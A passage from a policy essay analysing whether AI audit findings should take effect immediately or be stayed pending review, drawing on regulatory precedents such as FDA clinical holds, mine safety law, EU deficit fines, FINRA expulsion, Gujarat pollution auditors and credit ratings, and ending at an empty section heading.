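In general, a developer profits from keeping its model on the market during the review when its weekly earnings times the length of the review exceed the fine times the probability of losing. With these numbers, to remove that incentive and still keep the stay, a legislature would have to raise the fine above 650 or shorten the review to less than 12 weeks. The shorter review seems better, because it gets an unsafe model off the market sooner even if the developer ignores the fine.

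If the order applies at once, the developer has no such choice, but one developer in five loses 520 because of a mistake. A developer that wins the review does not get the money back unless the law provides compensation. A provisional order that lapses after 45 days cuts the loss to about 129.

| Rule | Weeks on sale during the review | Developer that loses the review | Developer that wins the review |
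|---|---|---|---|
| Order stayed | 26 | Earns 520 and pays 300 | Earns 520 |
| Order applies at once | 0 | Earns nothing | Loses 520 |
| Order applies at once but lapses after 45 days | About 19.6 | Earns 391 and pays 300 | Loses 129 |

The last row assumes that nobody confirms the order before it lapses and that the fine still covers later sales. The developer then stands to gain 391 and faces an expected fine of 240, so it puts the model back on sale, whether or not the model is safe. An expiry date works well only if the reviewer can decide before then. Its main use may be to make the authority hold a fast review, since the authority otherwise loses its order.

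These figures cover only the developer. Suppose an unsafe model does *h* units of harm a week to other people, net of any good it does them. Halting the model during the review prevents an average of 0.8*h* of harm a week and costs an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 a week in earnings lost to mistaken orders. By this measure, the order should apply at once if *h* is more than 5. If the authority were right only one time in five, *h* would have to be more than 80.

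A longer review increases the losses from either mistake, but it does not change which default is better. That depends on how often the authority is right and how much harm a bad model does each week, and nobody has a good estimate of either for AI auditors. Counting what users lose when a safe model is withdrawn would raise both thresholds.

Some harm also can't be undone by a later ruling. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. A stay that let the developer publish during the review would therefore settle the case in its favour, whatever the reviewer later decided.

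American courts often avoid a fixed default by deciding case by case whether to grant a stay. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a judge considers whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. This is roughly the calculation above without the numbers. The judge still takes days or weeks to rule, and whether the order applies in the meantime has to be settled separately.

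### When the auditor has not answered

A week before launch, the auditor may still be testing. If the law requires a certificate, the product stays off the market until the auditor issues one. Other laws permit the launch if the auditor has not decided within a set time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the permissive rule for drug trials. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the agency and may start 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". FDA staff can impose a hold by telephone, either because the trial looks too dangerous or because the application contains too little information for them to judge the danger. A reviewer who lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion in 30 days therefore doesn't have to let the trial begin.

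In June 2026, OpenAI, itself a developer, proposed a similar deadline for AI models. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asks Congress to require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

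The resemblance to drug trials is fairly weak, because the FDA can stop a trial on day 29, whereas OpenAI wants CAISI to have no power to block a release. A missed deadline would therefore mostly affect what the public learns. A developer that gets its evaluation on time must publish the findings and its response, but if CAISI hasn't finished, there may be no findings to publish.

A first drug trial also exposes a few dozen volunteers to the drug under medical supervision. A model release is more like putting the drug on sale, which American law forbids until the FDA has approved it, however long the agency takes. The 30-day rule would be a better precedent for letting a developer give an untested model to a small group of supervised users.

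In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology with the same title as OpenAI's paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She proposes matching the agency's funding to its workload, or having a missed deadline trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, which Khan thinks would fall short mainly in hiring expert staff, because AI companies can pay them more.

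OpenAI's worry is reasonable, even if the deadline also suits its business. If silence meant refusal, an agency could keep a model off the market by not finishing, without giving a reason that the developer could appeal. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to want to avoid a single government censor between a company and its release. A limited extension seems to meet both concerns. With two extra weeks, the developer in the example would lose a modest 40 units, and the agency would still have to finish.

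The deadline also needs a starting point. OpenAI's paper leaves the length of the evaluation to Congress and has no rule for a developer that hands over the model late or gives testers poor access. If the deadline still applied, such a developer could stall until it passed and then release the model without a decision from CAISI. Starting the evaluation period only when CAISI has working access to the model and its safeguards would remove the incentive to stall.

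### Mines and other workplaces

US safety law has used both defaults for decades. Under the section of the mine-safety statute reproduced in govinfo's *Citations and orders*, an inspector's citation must set a reasonable time for correcting the violation. Contesting the citation does not extend that time. Nolichuckey, a mine operator, disputed six citations about conveyor-belt guards and asked the federal review commission to suspend the repairs while it considered the case. According to a summary by Ezel, the commission held that the law bars such a suspension.

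In most other workplaces, an employer that contests a citation doesn't have to correct the hazard until the contest ends. Michaels (2010), who then headed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), told Congress that contests could last a decade or more. OSHA found 33 contested cases from fiscal years 1999 to 2009 in which a worker later died at the same site before the final order.

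That is about three cases a year, in a country where more than 5,000 people died at work each year. OSHA did not show that the disputed hazard caused any of the 33 deaths, and it gave no count of deaths at similar sites where employers made repairs at once. The figure shows that people die while contests continue, but not how many of them a different default would have saved. It also leaves out injuries and slow illnesses, which might be the larger part of the harm.

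Comparing accident rates in mines and other workplaces wouldn't settle the matter either. The law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, while OSHA and its state partners had just over 2,200 inspectors for almost nine million workplaces. If mines got safer faster than other workplaces, more frequent inspections might be the reason.

Michaels also mentioned some evidence against the change he wanted. Business representatives had testified at hearings in the early 1990s that most employers correct hazards during a contest anyway. If so, suspending the duty to correct hazards matters only for the minority that don't. Those could easily be the employers with the most dangerous sites or the most expensive repairs, but Michaels offered no figures on them.

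The evidence about bargaining is more persuasive. Because OSHA can't require an employer to fix a hazard while a citation is being contested, it often lowers the fine to persuade the employer not to contest. Michaels blamed this practice for an average penalty of about $1,000, when the maximum for a serious violation was $7,000. Open Casebook's *Chapter 3* describes the same incentive and partly defends it, since the law's purpose is to get hazards fixed, but says that lower fines give employers no financial reason to comply beforehand.

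An AI regulator might not be able to make that bargain. In the 26-week example, the developer expects to gain 280 by continuing, so it would refuse to stop even if the regulator cancelled the whole fine. OSHA's offers work because guards and railings are cheap. A developer might accept a similar offer if it only had to repair a filter, but it would probably refuse if it had to withdraw its best product.

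Oregon runs its own workplace safety programme and has required employers since the 1970s to correct serious violations even while contesting them. Lawyers have argued in legislative hearings that this is unfair to employers, but by 2010 nobody had challenged the rule in court. Congress didn't pass the federal bill that Michaels supported, which would have copied the rule and let employers appeal separately against the duty to correct violations at once.

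Oregon and the mine law mostly require repairs, so an operator that wins its case has lost little more than the cost of a repair, such as installing a conveyor guard. Their experience is a reasonable argument for requiring an AI developer to restore a broken safeguard or turn monitoring back on while it appeals. It is less relevant to an order to withdraw a model, because the developer in the example could lose 520 if the order is mistaken.

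### The fine that nobody blocked

The EU went further in its rules on government budgets by making sanctions hard for even finance ministers to stop. The European Commission monitors the deficits of countries that use the euro. Before 2011 it could recommend penalties, but a large majority of finance ministers had to vote for them, and ministers whose own countries might be penalized next had a reason to be lenient. In November 2003 the ministers declined to adopt the Commission's recommendations against France and Germany.

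Under Regulation 1173/2011, a fine that the European Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days. This reform allowed a minority of governments to let a fine through, whereas previously a minority could block one by withholding their votes. The standard fine was 0.2% of the country's annual economic output.

The rule had its first real test in July 2016, when the ministers agreed with the Commission that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. That decision required the Commission to recommend a fine within 20 days. The standard fine for Spain would have been about €2 billion, but the regulation let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine because of exceptional economic circumstances, or after a reasoned request from the government concerned. Both governments sent one. The Commission recommended a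 fine of zero for each, and the ministers let the recommendation stand.

Reverse voting worked as the law intended, but the proposed fine was zero. This suggests that discretion had moved to the proposal stage. Once the ministers could no longer easily stop a fine, Spain and Portugal had good reason to focus on the body that proposed it.

The evidence is thin, since the Commission dealt with both countries in the same month. It may have thought it foolish to fine two governments recovering from a deep recession, and it might have recommended the same under the old rules. British voters had also just chosen to leave the EU, which made it a bad time to punish two other members. Still, a legislature that lets an auditor's finding take effect by default should expect developers to try harder to influence it. The legislature could at least require the auditor to publish its reasons for reducing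 a sanction to zero.

### Expulsion before review

American law limits a private body's power to impose sanctions that take effect by default, before any review. The leading case concerns the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization funded by the brokerage industry that polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most firms that trade shares for the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts them out of business.

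FINRA's rules suspend most of its sanctions while the SEC reviews them, but expulsion, the harshest sanction, takes effect without waiting for that review. In 2023 FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm Alpine Securities for allegedly breaking an earlier order, and Alpine sued to stop the proceeding.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* on 22 November 2024. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the court ordered a limited injunction barring FINRA from giving effect to an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it. The court thought Alpine was likely to show that FINRA's power to "unilaterally expel a member" violated the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government power that Congress can give to private bodies. It also accepted that expulsion would cause Alpine irreparable harm.

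The law firm Stradley notes that the ruling covers only expulsion in expedited proceedings, and FINRA may still expel a firm once the SEC has affirmed the decision or the time for seeking review has run out. The court reached only a preliminary view of the law. It let FINRA continue the proceeding, though Judge Justin Walker dissented in part and would have given Alpine more relief. Alpine then asked the Supreme Court to consider broader arguments, several of which the appeals court had not reached, according to FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

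Under *Alpine*, which adds to the older cases on private power, a government agency probably has to review a sanction as severe as expulsion before it takes effect, rather than only being able to reverse it later. A private AI auditor could still test a model, condemn it and publish its reasons. But if federal law let the auditor shut a developer out of the market immediately, the developer would have a good argument for an injunction.

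This matters because several AI companies want to copy FINRA. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most capable models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). It would be funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. The body would write tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception by AI agents, and would keep some of the tests secret from the companies. It would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as "frontier" and would leave the rest alone.

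Hassabis's plan has two stages. At first, companies would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release, so a company could presumably launch even if the body hadn't finished its review or had found a fault. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, so an unfinished review would block deployment there. Hassabis doesn't propose a deadline for the verdict or a way to appeal it.

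*Alpine* has little bearing on the voluntary stage, because a company that promises to wait for a favourable result is limiting itself, and Congress has not given anyone power. The companies could even sign contracts that made a failed test binding on them immediately, and a court could enforce those like other contracts.

The compulsory stage is more open to legal challenge. A developer whose model failed could argue that a private body had barred it from trading before any official had reviewed the case. The body could answer that rejecting one model is much milder than closing a whole firm, and that the developer was not yet selling the model. The court in *Alpine* had no reason to decide between these arguments. The body's position would be weaker if it withdrew a pass from a model already in wide use, especially if the developer had only one product.

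Congress could avoid the problem by having an official confirm each failure before it took effect. But the appeals court wanted the SEC to review the merits of an expulsion in full, so approval from an official who had read only a summary might not be enough. A full review needs experts and time. If the model stayed on sale during the review, the developer would earn 520, as in the first row of the table above.

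A quicker arrangement would let the official issue a provisional order while the full review went on. The private body would supply the technical finding, and the government would order the temporary halt. The official would need authority from Congress and would have to be willing to act within days on the private body's evidence.

The leaders of the largest AI companies broadly agree on outside testing before release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want a body that can limit access to systems it considers too dangerous. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June plan for CAISI. Altman may have changed his position, since TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that he signalled support for the Hassabis plan in July. *Alpine* would not be an obstacle to the federal agency that Amodei preferred, because the government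 itself would make the decision.

In July, Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In mid-September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were still exploring the idea.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

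Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce issues emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks, and these orders apply at once. An IVO's referral can prompt one. To limit the damage from a mistaken order, the July text in the US House of Representatives includes expiry dates and a fast hearing.

It uses two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. A final order needs a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it, and the Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in force. If the Secretary has published methods for testing such risks, the written finding must include a technical assessment that applies them, but a provisional order does not need one.

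Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and let it respond or repair the fault. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. After that, the timetable is as follows:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The provisional order reaches the developer and takes effect |
| By day 10 | The developer may apply for an expedited hearing |
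| Within 30 days of the application | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides |
| Day 45 at the latest | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes provisional orders as expiring after 45 days, but a developer can end the order sooner by applying quickly for a hearing. The order then lapses seven days after the Secretary decides on the application. If the developer applies on day 1 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary has until day 38 to issue a final order.

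The Secretary can't issue a final order until the hearing decision is out. If the application is still undecided on day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. This protects developers from an indefinite halt while the department fails to decide. But it also has the weakness that Khan found in OpenAI's deadline, because a department short of experts might lose a justified order through delay.

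The 45-day limit caps a wrongly halted developer's loss at about 129 only if the Secretary admits the mistake or lets the order lapse. If the Secretary issues a final order on day 45, the halt can last 135 days, for a loss of about 386. One full renewal extends the halt to 225 days and raises the loss to about 643. The bill sets no limit on renewals, but each one requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

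Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the halted model and any later model that the developer trains in substantial part on the halted model's outputs. This makes it hard for the developer to evade the order by releasing a slightly different model, but it could make a mistaken order much more expensive, since the developer might have to rebuild the training data for its next model.

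A repair can end the halt early, because the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the order's conditions or the imminent risk has gone. The developer can apply at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. In the opening case, a developer that rebuilt its filter in two days might therefore wait another two weeks for permission to launch. If it had been warned first, it could have made the repair and perhaps avoided the order.

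No court may review a provisional order before a final one exists, except to hear a claim that the emergency powers themselves are unconstitutional. A developer who complained instead that the Secretary had misunderstood a jailbreak report might wait 45 days before any judge could consider the evidence.

Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the suit unless the judge suspends it. The judge can set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, which gives the Secretary considerable latitude on technical questions. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can, but it has no deadline for a ruling, so a 90-day order could expire before the judge decides whether it is valid.

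Until then, the only review comes from the department that issued the order. The Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But either the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses decides whether the proof is sufficient. An official who has told Congress that a model threatens a catastrophe, as the bill requires within three days, may find it awkward to conclude a month later that it doesn't.

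An immediate halt is easy to defend in the 26-week example if the risk really is imminent, because the weekly harm from an unsafe model could be enormous. The case for a halt gets weaker the more officials stretch the loosely defined word "imminent" to justify it. An independent hearing officer, or a judge who could consider a stay within the first week or two, would catch some unjustified orders early. The model could stay off the market in the meantime, so adding this review would give up very little protection.

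## How binding force changes what developers disclose and auditors report

A judge or hearing officer who reviews an order relies mostly on what the developer showed the auditor and what the auditor chose to write down. Both can change with the consequences of the report. If a bad report can take a model off the market, the developer has more reason to withhold evidence or hire a lenient auditor, and an auditor who wants repeat business has more reason to go along. A legislature that gives findings more force therefore can't assume the findings will stay the same.

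### What disclosure costs the developer

Suppose the developer in the 26-week example, whose model earns 20 units a week, finds a record during an audit showing that the safeguards fail on certain requests. The auditor hasn't asked for the record and has a one-in-four chance of finding the fault without it. If the audit is advisory, handing over the record costs the developer a repair, say 10 units. If the audit is binding and leads to a 45-day halt, handing it over costs about 129 units in lost earnings. Hiding the record costs nothing unless the auditor finds the fault, and then the developer loses the same amount plus a penalty for concealment.

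With these odds, a developer does better by disclosing a fault only if the penalty for concealment is more than three times the loss from disclosing it. The penalty must therefore exceed 30 units under the advisory audit and 387 under the binding one. In general, if disclosure loses the developer *L* and the auditor would find the fault anyway with probability *p*, the penalty has to exceed *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*. A law that makes findings binding without raising the penalty for concealment therefore makes hiding faults more attractive. Better detection lowers the penalty needed. If the auditor had an even chance of finding the fault, a penalty of just over 129 units would be enough under the binding audit.

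Much of what a developer can do to protect itself is legal. It can decline to run a test whose result it would have to hand over, or have its lawyers commission the most sensitive work so that the results are privileged. An advisory finding can also hurt the developer if the auditor publishes it, so binding and advisory audits differ only in degree.

The closest case with data comes from credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. A US rule restricts companies from sharing important news with some investors before others, but it used to exempt what companies told the agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended that exemption. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) reports that the agencies began to issue downgrades after companies' public announcements instead of before them, which suggests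 that companies were giving them less bad news in private. The parallel is loose because the reform changed the legal risk of talking to an agency, not the force of its ratings. Still, it suggests that companies are less candid when candour becomes riskier.

### Why interested parties blur what they say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out economists' standard general model of what happens when a well-informed party advises someone who wants something slightly different. As a numerical example, suppose a developer knows how wide a release the evidence about its model justifies, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everyone), with every value equally likely. An official decides how wide the release will be and wants to match that figure. The developer wants a release 0.1 wider than the evidence justifies. It can say anything without penalty, and the official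 can't check.

1. Suppose the official believed exact figures. A developer whose model justified 0.3 would report 0.4 and get precisely the release it wanted.
2. The official knows this and marks every figure down. Developers respond by exaggerating more, and exact figures stop carrying information.
3. A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the developer says only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The official picks the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".
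4. A developer whose model justifies exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Any developer below that point does better by saying "low", and any developer above it does better by saying "high". Nobody gains by lying.

Crawford and Sobel proved that the informed party in this kind of setting always reveals only a range. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that fewer ranges are possible as the two parties' interests move apart. In the example, a gap of 0.05 allows three ranges, and at 0.25 or more the official can believe nothing the developer says.

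A company that says only that its safeguards are "strong" may be trying to mislead, or may be making the most precise claim a sceptical official would believe.

### When a binding decision gets more out of the developer

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) added a neutral third party to this model. The informed party reports to the third party, who then either makes a recommendation the decision-maker can ignore (mediation) or announces a decision the decision-maker must carry out (arbitration). The paper worked out the best rule for each.

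Under the best arbitration rule, the arbitrator gives the developer whatever release it asks for, up to a cap (0.9 in the example). Below the cap, the developer gets what it wants by asking for it, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The official accepts a release 0.1 wider than it would like in return for one that follows the evidence closely. A mediator can't use this rule, because an official who learned the truth from the recommendation would cut the release back by 0.1, and the developer would expect this.

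The best a mediator can do is add noise by sometimes making a recommendation unrelated to the developer's report. This weakens the link between what the developer says and what happens to it, so reporting honestly hurts the developer a little less.

Putting numbers into the formulas gives the official's average loss, measured as the squared distance between the actual release and the one the evidence justifies:

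| Procedure | Developer wants 0.1 more | Developer wants 0.4 more |
|---|---|---|
| Official decides with no information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One report that nobody can check | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Neutral mediator, non-binding | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| Neutral arbitrator, binding | 0.009 | 0.075 |

Arbitration never does worse than mediation, since an arbitrator could always copy the mediator's rule. When the parties' interests are fairly close, arbitration cuts the loss by about 70% compared with mediation. When their interests are far apart, it barely helps, and once the gap between them exceeds 0.5, the decision under the best binding rule doesn't depend on what the developer reports.

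In the model, the developer has to live with the outcome under either procedure. Arbitration only adds that the official can't depart from it, so the result doesn't prove that AI audits should bind developers. The closest AI proposal is the option Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", under which a favourable evaluation can leave a government agency with no grounds to act. Goltsman and colleagues' result offers some support for that option, because a developer may disclose more if it knows that officials can't go beyond the agreed consequences. But this works only if the consequences are lenient, and few people who want binding audits want lenient consequences.

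Several assumptions also fit AI badly. One is that the third party is neutral, whereas developers mostly choose their evaluators. Others are that everyone knows how far the developer's interests differ from the official's, and that nobody can use payments to change anyone's incentives. An auditor who deliberately added noise to a safety finding would soon lose the public's trust.

An AI auditor can run tests and read records, so the assumption that nobody can check anything is too pessimistic. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of theory in which a party can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A sceptical auditor can then assume that withheld evidence is unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to draw an unfavourable inference when a company refuses access rests on the same idea. This works if the auditor knows the evidence exists. It wouldn't have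 helped in the example above, because the auditor didn't know about the record.

The model also assumes that the informed party already knows the truth, but in AI auditing someone has to decide what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns whatever serves their own aims, but when the expert has to persuade someone else, that person discounts self-serving advice. In the class of problems they identify, this pushes the expert towards information that is equally useful to both, and the other person does better by taking advice than by delegating the decision. An AI auditor with the final say might likewise spend its time on the questions it finds most interesting, while one who has to convince an official would have more reason to study what the official needs. The theory therefore gives reasons for and against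 binding force, and which matter more depends on how good the auditor's incentives are.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, less than it would have cost to take all the measurements.

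The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on readings | Very few | An independent team repeated a random 20% |
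| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The independent teams, from engineering colleges, arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. Near the end of the second year they also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with the teams' readings in both groups.

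Under the old rules, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors found 93% of plants compliant, while the second measurements found 59% over the limit. Auditors placed 73% of their particle readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the second team found only 19%. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without looking too good. Similar clustering is likely just on the safe side of any test score threshold that triggers an automatic consequence.

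The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the drop wasn't just a result of better auditors moving to the better-paid work.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

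Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Auditors' readings rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year.

The experiment tested auditors' incentives and did not vary whether their findings were binding. In both groups, audit reports went to the regulator, which decided how to respond. The regulator had real power and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of these plants in the year before the experiment, but it had mostly stopped using audit reports because it didn't believe them. Honest reports seem to have changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator might now act on them. If Gujarat had made the old reports binding and changed nothing else, it would have given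 official approval to many false readings, and plants would have had more reason to pay for them.

Pollution is also much easier to check than a model's safety, because there is a legal limit and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. A second AI evaluator could repeat a jailbreak test, and a large difference in the results might expose careless work. But two honest evaluators might still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. A bonus for matching each other's opinions would mostly reward conformity, so it would have to depend on reproducible results instead. Nobody could repeat the experiment on frontier developers either, because there are far too few of them for a random comparison to show anything.

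### When credit ratings became law

Credit ratings show what can happen when private opinions gain automatic legal effects. Rating agencies began in the early twentieth century by selling manuals to investors, who could ignore them. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) describes how regulators changed this. In 1936 the US Treasury barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1951 insurance regulators began to tie insurers' capital requirements to their bonds' risk ratings. In 1975 the SEC did much the same for brokers and decided which agencies' ratings would count. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, writes that regulators "had endowed third-party safety judgments with the force of law".

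No official had to approve a credit rating before it took effect. One grade could determine whether a bank was allowed to own a bond, and from the early 1970s the borrower usually paid for the rating.

Behr and colleagues tested whether the 1975 rules made ratings worse. They found that among companies with the same Moody's rating, those rated after the change were more likely to default than those rated before it. The published version of the study, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, also reports that companies first rated Baa, the lowest grade that counts as safe, were 19% more likely to fall to a speculative grade if they received the rating after the change. The researchers found no similar effect when they repeated the test using other years as the date of the change. Moody's had already switched to charging borrowers in 1970, so that switch doesn't easily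 explain the result.

However, the 1975 rules both gave ratings more legal force and protected three agencies from competition. Behr and colleagues blame the resulting market power, but their data can't separate its effect from that of the added legal force. A lawmaker who wants binding audits should worry about both, because a law that recognises only licensed auditors also guarantees those auditors a market.

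Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016), in *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?*, studied a rating agency that charged investors instead of borrowers. After the SEC recognised its ratings for regulatory use, they remained timelier and more even-handed between good and bad news than those of a recognised agency that borrowers paid. The study covers only one investor-paid agency, but it suggests that legal force is most harmful when the company under examination pays the examiner.

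Companies also shop for credit ratings when they need their legal effect. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found in *Tiebreaker Certification and Multiple Credit Ratings* that companies tended to get an additional rating for regulatory purposes, and that this rating gave investors little information about whether the company would repay.

These incentives contributed to the crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite research showing that, at one agency, the team that monitored such securities after the sale judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the banks. The agency thus had the knowledge to grade them more accurately, but the team dealing with the banks made less use of it.

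### What happened when the legal effects went away

Dodd-Frank told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, and the SEC (2014) took them out of several rules for brokers. The use of ratings still grew, which suggests that legal force wasn't the main reason people relied on them. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner examined the rules that bond funds set for their own managers in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income*, first issued in 2019 and later updated. By 2020, 94% of US funds used ratings in some way, and the share that didn't had fallen by almost half since 2010. They attributed this partly to the lack of a practical alternative. An AI auditor whose verdict has no legal force could likewise determine what companies can sell, if enough customers and insurers make that verdict a condition of their contracts.

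Insurance regulators had already replaced ratings in the capital rules for mortgage-backed securities in 2009. Becker and Opp, in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, calculated that by 2012 insurers had to hold $3.73 billion against these securities, when they would have had to hold $19.36 billion under the old rules. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that insurers became much more likely to keep mortgage securities after a downgrade than to keep other downgraded assets. These findings are weak evidence for ratings, since the new rules also dropped the buffer against unexpected losses, but they do show that taking a decision away from a flawed private rater can make matters worse if the replacement is lax. US insurance regulators still use ratings for much else, but the NAIC, their national association, says they can now challenge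 a rating in limited circumstances.

Dodd-Frank reduced the legal force of ratings but also exposed the agencies to new penalties, so it is hard to tell whether losing legal force made ratings more honest. According to Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), three economists found that the agencies afterwards graded corporate bonds as speculative 20% more often and issued nearly twice as many false warnings. Share and bond prices reacted to downgrades about half as strongly as before, presumably because investors found the downgrades less informative. Jones, Alsakka and colleagues likewise found in *Regulating rating agencies* that European reforms made ratings of financial institutions more cautious without improving them. An auditor under threat can make a report too harsh as well as too lenient.

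### Scholl and Fathom on a market for verifiers

The history of credit ratings is the main evidence in a dispute about IVOs, the licensed private auditors in the FRONTIER Act. Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so a law that fixed one method of testing would soon be out of date. It expects IVOs to compete to find better tests, under threat of losing their licences if their work fails in practice. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, has also argued that such bodies could keep technical facts separate from political choices.

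Scholl, a policy analyst, replies in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the verifiers would compete on speed and cost, because those are what developers want to buy. Scholl points out that the credit rating agencies also had government recognition. If one agency refused a top grade, a bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Strict agencies would have lost business at once, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten the firm. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. Some buyers of AI might also prefer a lenient verifier, since others would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

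Scholl was criticising a voluntary scheme similar to California's SB 813. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers couldn't avoid an audit, but they could choose the least demanding firm, so Scholl's main criticism would still apply.

A good reputation can restrain an auditor, but it takes time to build. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its clients after Enron collapsed, as Scholl acknowledges. Langenbucher argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that specialist newcomers to AI compliance have no such reputation to lose, so it is rational for them to issue overly favourable certificates. Some current evaluators behave differently. METR, for instance, publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in November, even though it depends on Anthropic for access. But METR is a non-profit, and no launch depended on its opinion. Nobody yet knows how a commercial verifier would behave if a bad report could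 block a release by its largest client.

Scholl is right about shopping, and the Gujarat results give a concrete example of the problem. The claim that random assignment would destroy competition is less convincing. In Gujarat, auditors couldn't compete for the goodwill of plants, but in the second year they earned more for accurate work. A government could go further and give more accurate verifiers more assignments. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator, which is closer to what Fathom says it wants than a market in which the developer chooses. Scoring accuracy is again the difficulty, but Fathom's plan also has to solve it for the government to know whose licence to revoke.

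### Four remedies

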